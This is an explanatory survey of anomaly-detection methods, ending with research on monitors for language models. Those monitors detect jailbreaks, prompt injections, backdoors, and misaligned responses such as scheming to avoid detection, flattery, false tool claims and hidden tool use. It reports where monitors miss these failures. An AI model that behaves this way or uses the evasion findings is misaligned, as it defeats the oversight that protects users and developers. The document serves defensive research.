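Magesh and colleagues used CIFAR-10 or house numbers (SVHN) as normal data and tested four collections of anomalies for each. They combined Mahalanobis and GRAM scores from several layers with one energy score, for a total of 11 scores for a ResNet and nine for a DenseNet. They compared this combination with the sum of the GRAM scores, the energy score alone, and the Mahalanobis score from the last layer before the class outputs.

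They also tested a voting rule they call naive averaging, which gives each score its own threshold and flags an input if at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. The table shows the lowest and highest detection rates, in per cent, across the four anomaly collections at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Normal data, network | Mahalanobis | GRAM | Energy | Vote | Multiple testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
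| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83–91 | 92–96 | 73–81 | 81–91 | 97–98 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 83–93 | 80–90 | 42–97 | 81–84 | 95–98 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 94–96 | 92–98 | 81–85 | 86–97 | 97–100 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 94–96 | 70–94 | 54–71 | 77–96 | 95–100 |

Multiple testing had the highest detection rate for every anomaly collection with both networks. With SVHN as the normal data, its rate varied more between collections than the Mahalanobis score's, but with CIFAR-10, it varied much less than that of any of the three single scores. For example, with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the energy score caught 97% of scenes but only 42% of house numbers, while multiple testing caught 98% and 95%.

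Different scores caught different anomalies. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the Mahalanobis scores from the second, third and fifth layers helped detect scenes and ImageNet photographs but not house numbers. The fourth layer's scores were more useful for house numbers. The vote probably did poorly because it misses anomalies that stand out in only a few scores.

The comparison leaves out the standardised sum, which would be a stronger baseline than a vote. The energy score may also be weaker than usual, because Magesh and colleagues set its temperature to 100. At that temperature, the score depends mostly on the average of the values in the formula and very little on the largest.

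In their CIFAR-100 results with the ResNet, summing the GRAM scores detected more anomalies in all four collections than combining them by multiple testing. For house numbers, the sum detected 71.6% and multiple testing detected 58.5%. This would make sense if the anomalies raised the GRAM scores at many layers, since a sum adds up many small increases.

Magesh and colleagues also tested the Bonferroni version on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At equal false-alarm rates, the Benjamini–Hochberg version's detection rate was at least as high in all 16 comparisons and up to 3.5 points higher. A constant like C makes no difference when false-alarm rates are equal, so these results don't show which version detects more with the stricter cut-offs that the guarantee requires.

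### Why no rule catches every anomaly

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, exactly 5% of normal inputs must have score combinations that trigger an alarm. Making the detector more sensitive to one kind of anomaly uses part of this 5%, so the detector has to become less sensitive to another kind.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with two independent scores that follow standard bell curves for normal inputs. If anomalies raise one score and lower the other by the same amount, the sum has exactly the same distribution for anomalies as for normal inputs. The next table extends their example to shifts of two standard deviations and gives the detection rate at 5% false alarms for the sum, the original Benjamini–Hochberg rule, and the squared distance from the average scores of normal inputs.

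| Average scores of anomalies | Sum (%) | Benjamini–Hochberg (%) | Squared distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 88 | 78 | 72 |
| (2, 0) | 41 | 53 | 42 |
| (2, −2) | 5 | 52 | 72 |
| (−2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 72 |

None of the rules is best in every row. The squared distance also reacts to unusually low scores, as does the method of Darrin and colleagues, which looks for unusual lists of layer scores. But the squared distance catches fewer anomalies than the sum when both scores rise. A user who knows that anomalies always raise both scores should use the sum. Without that knowledge, the user can't tell from normal data which rule to choose.

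A conformal guarantee holds for all three rules, but no similar guarantee is possible for detection. Whatever rule a detector uses, the anomalies could all fall among the inputs it accepts.

### Would more normal data help?

Fang, Li and colleagues examined whether an algorithm could learn to detect anomalies from normal examples alone in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), gives the full results.

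One definition of learnability starts with two sets: the pairs of normal and anomalous distributions that might occur, and the detectors the algorithm can choose from. The algorithm gets n labelled normal examples and no anomalies. Detection is learnable if the expected error of the chosen detector approaches that of the best available one as n grows. This must happen for every pair of distributions, at a rate that doesn't depend on the pair.

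If any pair of distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable, because normal inputs and anomalies may overlap. The earlier bell-curve example shows why. Normal inputs are centred on 0, and anomalies on either 2 or −2. If anomalies are centred on 2, the best detector flags values above 1. If they are centred on −2, it flags values below −1. With equal numbers of normal inputs and anomalies, each detector has an error rate of 15.9% in the case it is best for.

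The algorithm sees the same normal data in both cases, so it has no basis for choosing between the two detectors. The best compromise flags values more than about 1.34 from zero and has an error rate of 21.7% in both cases. No other detector has a lower average error rate across the two cases. Even with unlimited normal data, the algorithm can't lower the error rate from 21.7% to 15.9% in both cases.

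Detection can be unlearnable even if normal inputs and anomalies never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this for sets of detectors with a finite VC dimension, which measures how flexibly the detectors can divide up a set of points. For detectors based on fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, even without overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, so no training set could come close to covering them.

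They also find that detection is learnable in some cases, including images where the anomalies differ clearly from normal data in both subject and style. They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability to a non-uniform version, which lets the algorithm collect as many normal examples as it needs, with no limit fixed in advance. They prove that this is still not enough if we assume only that normal inputs and anomalies don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is still compatible with infinitely many pairs of distributions.

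The table shows which further assumptions make detection learnable.

| Assumption besides no overlap | Learnable with unlimited examples | Learnable with a limit fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of more than τ between normal inputs and anomalies | Yes | Yes, if the region of normal inputs has a bounded size |
| A smooth probability density for normal inputs or for anomalies | Yes | Yes, if the region of normal inputs has a bounded size |
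| A convex region of normal inputs, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex region and a probability density for normal inputs | Yes | No |

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. "Smooth" here means Hölder-continuous, which limits how abruptly the density can change.

With a known gap τ, Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector. It accepts an input if some training example lies within τ of it. No anomaly can be that close, so the algorithm never accepts one, and it wrongly rejects fewer normal inputs as the training examples cover more of the normal region.

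Filling that region can take an enormous number of examples. Dividing each side of the region into ten parts gives 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions. The user also has to know τ, but normal data can't show how close the nearest anomalies will be.

### Estimating performance on unlabelled inputs

A deployed detector produces scores for inputs that nobody has labelled. Zhang, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection*, try to estimate the AUROC from these scores. They noticed that scores for a mixture of normal inputs and anomalies often form two clusters, which are further apart when the detector works well.

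Their method divides the scores into two groups and measures the distance between them, which they call the Gscore. A linear regression then predicts the AUROC:

predicted AUROC = θ₁ · Gscore + θ₀

They fitted the regression using 150 labelled anomaly datasets and tested it on 50 others, with CIFAR-10 as the main set of normal data. The Gscore correlated strongly with the true AUROC, and they report that the method still worked on test sets of only 50 images.

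Zhang, Deng and Zheng call this "unsupervised" because the new test set has no labels, but the regression needs labelled anomalies. It predicts how one detector will do on different test sets, and they leave ranking many detectors on one test set to future work. Multiplying all of a detector's scores by ten would make the simplest version of the Gscore ten times larger without improving detection, so Gscores from different detectors aren't directly comparable.

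The researchers tested on equal numbers of anomalous and normal images. If only one scan in 10,000 is anomalous, a clustering method may split the normal scans into two groups, for example by scanner, and wrongly rate the detector as good because the groups differ. The researchers acknowledge that two of their three ways of grouping the scores get worse when the numbers of anomalous and normal images are unequal.

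### Searching for anomalies that a detector misses

Another way to compare detectors is to search for their failures. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, start with a known collection of anomalies and search for the variants that a detector scores as most normal. They rotate, shift, stretch or recolour the images, or generate new ones with a network trained on the collection. The search requires only the detector's scores.

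The table gives the AUROC (%) for four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Except for the original images, the anomalies are the worst cases found.

| Detector | House numbers, original | Rotated, shifted or stretched | Recoloured | Generated | Faces, original | Faces, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 79.6 | 4.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 | 99.2 | 73.6 |
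| ATOM | 99.6 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 | 99.8 | 77.1 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 48.4 |

Outlier Exposure and ATOM train a classifier with additional outlier images. CSI combines several scores from a network trained without class labels. All four detectors look almost perfect on the original house numbers, but their performance differs greatly under the search. For this test, Yoon and colleagues tuned some of the Mahalanobis detector's settings on images from the same collection as the anomalies.

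The ranking depends on the starting collection. CSI was by far the best of the four on generated house numbers, but on generated faces it did much worse than Outlier Exposure and ATOM. Someone without representative anomalies can therefore use the search to find a weakness in a detector, but not to establish which detector is safest. Worst cases also don't show how often a detector will fail in ordinary use.

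### Choosing a detector from data without labels

Internal criteria are rules for selecting a detector using only the unlabelled data and the scores each candidate gives them. For example, one could choose the detector whose ranking agrees best with those of the others. This would fail if most of the candidates missed the same anomalies.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, tested seven such strategies on 39 detection tasks. Each strategy chose from 297 candidate models, made up of eight detectors with different settings. None of the strategies was good enough for practical use. The models they selected did only about as well as one state-of-the-art detector with randomly chosen settings.

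*We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2025) still describes the benefit of the available selection methods as limited. It also questions the benchmarks, using a deliberately crude detector. The detector's score is the share of an input's features that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of normal data. An input with 3 of its 20 features outside that range scores 15%.

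On ADBench, a benchmark of mostly tables of numbers, this rule came second among five detectors, ahead of two recent or neural methods. Its differences from the others weren't statistically significant. The rule can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's features has an ordinary value.

Röchner and colleagues propose grouping applications by properties such as the type of anomaly and the processing time available. A detector that works on one dataset in a group should then be a reasonable choice for the others. But to choose the right group, the user has to know what type of anomaly to expect.

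Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *MACRODATA*, built a much larger benchmark of 2,446 tabular datasets and compared 14 detectors. For each detector with settings, they averaged its results over several configurations, which approximates what a user can expect without anomalies to tune on. Results varied considerably with the settings, especially for neural detectors trained anew on each dataset.

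Pretrained detectors that need no tuning were among the best, and one of them, OutFormer, had the best average rank (4.84 out of 14). EGMM, an ensemble method, averaged 4.88 and nearest neighbours 6.68, while two of the neural detectors were below 11th place. These results are for tables of numbers, so they may not hold for layer scores from an image network.

Pretraining also doesn't remove the need for assumptions about anomalies. FoMo-0D, another of these detectors, learned from synthetic data in which outliers came from the same mixture of bell curves as normal points, but with larger variances. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench contains mainly outliers of this sort, which helps to explain FoMo-0D's good results there. They report that supervised methods, which learn from labelled anomalies, did significantly better on their new benchmarks than methods without labels.

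## Does a detector tuned on one kind of attack or failure catch others?

A detector tuned on one attack sometimes catches others almost as well, but it can rank a new attack as more normal than ordinary inputs. Researchers first tested this on image classifiers and later on language models.

### Attacks and accidents

Past attacks are a poorer guide to future inputs than past unintentional anomalies, because an attacker can learn which inputs the detector blocks and switch to others. Tuning on an attack can even make the examples of it obsolete, since attackers have little reason to keep using an attack that no longer works. By contrast, a pacemaker looks the same on a scan whichever detector the hospital uses, so last year's pacemaker scans are a good guide to next year's.

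A detector trained on known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules, can miss new ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes new types of jailbreak as attempts to get round earlier detectors. Its experiments imitate this by leaving one type out of training and testing only on that type. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective because the attacks change. The paper recommends continual retraining for gradual changes and a separate monitor for radically new attacks, but this monitor was less accurate on familiar inputs.

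Attackers don't affect the guarantee on false alarms, which concerns only normal inputs, but they can lower the detection rate.

### Transfer between attacks on image classifiers

Lee and colleagues tested transfer across four standard adversarial image attacks in 2018: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW. BIM repeats FGSM's small step several times, while DeepFool and CW search for very small changes that alter the predicted class.

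The researchers used 10% of the test images to fit a logistic regression and measured detection on the rest. In the "known" condition, they fitted and tested it on the same attack. In the "unknown" condition, they fitted it to FGSM images and tested it on the other three attacks. They compared their Mahalanobis detector with one that used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and another that combined kernel density, which measures how closely training examples surround an input's activations, with the top softmax probability.

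The table averages their AUROC values, in per cent, over two networks and three training sets.

| Detector | BIM, known | BIM, unknown | DeepFool, known | DeepFool, unknown | CW, known | CW, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 98.6 | 97.9 | 88.1 | 80.8 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| LID | 96.1 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 70.5 | 82.9 | 76.3 |
| Density and softmax | 83.4 | 46.9 | 79.5 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

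The Mahalanobis detector transferred best. In 14 of its 18 comparisons, tuning on FGSM instead of the attack being tested lowered the AUROC by less than two percentage points. The largest losses were on DeepFool, where the ResNets lost between 3 and 24 points. The DenseNets never lost more than two points on any attack. For example, on DeepFool the AUROC fell from 95.7% to 72.2% with the ResNet trained on house numbers (SVHN), but stayed at 83.4% with the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. The ResNets also lost more than the DenseNets when Lee and colleagues used FGSM images as stand-ins for natural anomalies.

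These results probably overstate how well tuning transfers to a determined attacker. All four attacks make small changes to pixels to fool the classifier, and none is designed to evade the detector.

### How fitted weights can reverse a ranking

With the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector based on density and softmax had an AUROC on BIM of 96.8% when fitted to BIM, but only 3.1% when fitted to FGSM. This is far below chance, so the detector consistently ranked BIM images as more normal than real ones. Its AUROC on BIM also fell below chance with two of the ResNets, to 16.2% and 43.2%.

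Multiplying every score by −1 would turn 3.1% into 96.9%, slightly better than the detector fitted to BIM. The scores therefore contained the information needed to detect BIM, but the fitted weights applied it in the wrong direction. A user without examples of BIM would have no way to know to flip the sign.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector combines two independent anomaly scores, one for low density and one for low confidence. Both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for normal inputs. The tuning attack raises the averages to 1 and 2, so logistic regression gives the scores weights in the ratio 1 to 2. A new attack raises the density score by 0.5 but lowers the low-confidence score by 3, because it makes the classifier more confident than it is on normal images. The new attack's weighted sum averages

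1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−3) = −5.5

while normal inputs average 0. The table gives the resulting AUROC for three ways of combining the scores.

| Rule | Tuning attack (1, 2) | New attack (0.5, −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the tuning attack | 94% | 4% |
| Equal weights | 93% | 11% |
| Squared distance from the normal average | 86% | 95% |

Equal weights don't prevent the reversal, because high confidence still counts as a sign that an input is normal. The squared distance, which also responds to unusually low scores, detects the new attack well but is less sensitive to the attack used for tuning.

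If every weight is positive, a reversal can happen only when the new attack lowers at least one score. Negative weights can cause a reversal even when the attack lowers no scores, as with the type B anomalies in the earlier two-layer example.

The BIM result may have a similar explanation. A single FGSM step can leave the classifier uncertain, while BIM's repeated steps can push it to a confident wrong answer. Lee and colleagues don't report the fitted weights, which would show whether this explanation is right.

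### Scoring the activations of a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer produces activations for every token. Detectors often use the last token's activations, because in most current models only these can depend on the whole text. They then compute the Mahalanobis distance as they would for images, except that researchers often fit a single Gaussian to all normal text because ordinary conversations have no natural classes.

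*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) fitted a Gaussian at every layer of BERT and similar models to detect linguistic anomalies. Its score is the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density:

−log p(φ) = d²/2 + ½ log |V| + (D/2) log 2π

Here φ is the list of activations, d is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, V is the covariance matrix and D is the number of activations. Only d depends on the input, so at any one layer this score ranks texts exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

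Later work looked for unusual behaviour by the model as well as unusual text. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, at each layer and combined the probes' outputs for each question into one list. They fitted a Gaussian to the lists for Alice's easy questions, without using examples of Bob's errors, and tested whether distance from it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They used easy questions for fitting because people may be able to check a model's answers only when the questions are easy.

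Results with such models have been mixed. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported in *mad research update* that accuracy on some datasets depended on settings that may be difficult to tune, and that none of its detectors was very accurate on others. Its second update, *mad research update 2*, describes a version of the Llama model that clearly behaved differently in the two contexts, but the detectors didn't catch this reliably. EleutherAI also replaced the Gaussian with a normalising flow, a neural network that can represent much more complicated distributions. This performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, so the Gaussian assumption was probably not the main problem.

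### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) mentions a benchmark called MAAD, which tests whether detectors can recognise misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. The paper reports that Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall across MAAD's seven kinds of failure. The four researchers behind MAAD later released MOOD, which also covers seven kinds of failure and is probably a revised version of MAAD. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes MOOD's design and results.

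MOOD compares anomaly detectors with guard models, classifiers trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure their training didn't cover. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations with no examples of the seven test failures.

Four of the test sets contain unfamiliar prompts as well as bad responses: jailbreaks, false claims about unavailable or failed tools, hidden tool use, and insecure code. The other three pair familiar kinds of prompt with unfamiliar responses. In these, the assistant schemes to avoid detection, flatters the user excessively, or tries to control the user's actions.

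The Mahalanobis detector is a single Gaussian fitted to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe training conversations. Feng and colleagues add its score to the guard model's:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

They choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce the detection rate for familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Suppose the guard model alone catches 90% of these, and λ values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 give 91%, 90% and 86%. They would choose 0.02. This method needs labelled examples of familiar failures, but not of unfamiliar ones.

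The next table shows detection rates, in per cent, when the threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard model is based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters. Perplexity, the other anomaly score, is high when a language model trained on safe conversations gives the text a low probability.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
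|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
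| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar failures but only 31.3% of unfamiliar ones. Adding the Mahalanobis score raised detection of unfamiliar failures to 38.1%. Feng and colleagues report an increase from 38.8% to 44.8%, but their averages also include the familiar failures.

The Mahalanobis score improved the average for all six guard models tested, but three of the seven failures remained almost undetectable. The table's best result for insecure code is 1.8%. For hidden tool use, adding both anomaly scores worked less well than adding the Mahalanobis score alone. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so it hardly changes when only a few tokens are unusual.

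The Mahalanobis result also depends on which of the guard model's activations the detector uses. The last token's activations gave the published average of 44.8%, while averaging activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, barely better than the guard model alone. Feng and colleagues compared these options on the test failures, so the gain may be smaller for someone who has to choose using only normal data.

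The anomaly score also raises many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced this to 7.6% without changing the average detection rate. Users can fix such false alarms once they notice them, but can't predict them from the 1% false-alarm rate set on familiar conversations.

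### More labelled failures or an anomaly detector?

Feng and colleagues also trained guard models on some of the test failures to see whether this helped detect the others. Training on a single extra failure helped most with failures similar to it. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, adding examples of hidden tool use raised the detection rate for false claims about tools from 0.1% to 16.7%.

They then compared two ways of using several failures. The first runs separate guard models, each trained on one extra failure, and flags a conversation if any of them does. The second trains one guard model on all the failures except the one being tested. The table shows both sets of results for Gemma 2 2B alongside those for the original guard model and the Mahalanobis score, again in per cent.

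| Failure in the test | Original guard model | With Mahalanobis | Any of six guard models | One guard model trained on the other six failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 27.4 | 36.7 | 46.3 | 44.1 |
| False claims about tools | 0.1 | 0.1 | 16.7 | 8.0 |
| Hidden tool use | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 22.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Scheming | 14.4 | 15.7 | 36.1 | 70.2 |
| Extreme flattery | 35.8 | 42.1 | 49.7 | 42.7 |

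Training on labeled examples of the other failures helped more than the Mahalanobis anomaly score for all six failures, although the differences were tiny for insecure code and flattery. On average, the Mahalanobis score raised the detection rate from 13% to 16%, while training on the other failures raised it to 31%. Much of the increase to 31% came from scheming.

For scheming and hidden tool use, the single guard model did much better than the six separate ones, so it must have learned something from the combination of failures. For jailbreaks, false claims about tools and flattery, it did worse. The comparison somewhat favours the six separate models, because six detectors that each have a 1% false alarm rate can have a combined rate of up to 6%.

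This is good evidence for supervised tuning when someone has labelled examples of many kinds of failure, but it comes from a small model that gained little from the Mahalanobis score. Also, two of the failures involve tools, so holding out one still leaves a similar one in the training data. Neither approach helped with insecure code, which doesn't closely resemble any of the other failures.

### Detectors fitted without examples of the attack

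*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents LCF, a four-step detector that combines all the layers of a language model using only 200 normal examples.

1. At the last token of the prompt, subtract each layer's activations from those of the next layer.
2. Measure how unusual each difference is with a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between activations.
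3. Standardise the resulting layer scores on normal data.
4. Treat the list of standardised scores as a new data point, and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the average list for normal inputs.

Like Darrin and colleagues' method for text classifiers, the last step checks whether the list of layer scores as a whole is unusual.

Min and colleagues tested LCF on jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an e-mail. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained the model to show only when the prompt contains a trigger. The researchers found preliminary evidence that jailbreaks disturb early layers most, prompt injections middle layers and backdoors later ones. If this holds, tuning the layer weights on jailbreaks would make them too low for the layers that reveal backdoors.

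Fewer than 1% of prompts with backdoor triggers got past the detector for two of the four models, but the averages were 9.4% for Llama-3-8B and 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. Much of this came from one backdoored version of each of these two models, where about 77% of triggered prompts got past. These versions produced the backdoor behaviour even on normal prompts, so the detector could barely separate normal prompts from triggered ones.

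Detection was also harder when the attack resembled the surrounding task. LCF caught every injection of malicious code into an e-mail, but with Llama-3-8B it caught only 43% of malicious code injections when the surrounding task was about code.

LCF wrongly flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of normal prompts in the backdoor tests, although Min and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 10%. One possible reason is that they left each normal example out in turn when fitting the last step, but not when estimating the statistics for the earlier steps. This would make the normal examples score lower than new inputs, which would set the threshold too low.

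Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, train a detector without any jailbreaks. They first use labelled requests to train a classifier at each layer of the model to separate safe requests from openly harmful ones. They then fit an autoencoder to the classifiers' outputs for safe requests, and flag inputs whose outputs it reconstructs poorly. Across three models and six kinds of jailbreak, the AUROC ranged from 88.0% to nearly 100%.

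GradSafe, another detector in their comparison, uses gradients computed from known harmful prompts as its reference. It did better than their own detector on one attack with all three models, but its AUROC was only 3.5% on another attack with one model. Rankings can evidently reverse even without fitted layer weights. Most of the detectors compared use hand-designed rules, so the results don't show whether an ordinary supervised probe would have done worse on new jailbreaks.

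Min and colleagues compared LCF with LLMScan, a supervised detector, on jailbreaks. LLMScan also reads the model's inner layers, but it needs labelled examples of each attack and separate training for each model. Its AUROC was on average 16 percentage points higher than LCF's with Llama-3-8B, but only 3 points higher with Qwen2.5-14B. Because LLMScan was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on, the comparison doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind.
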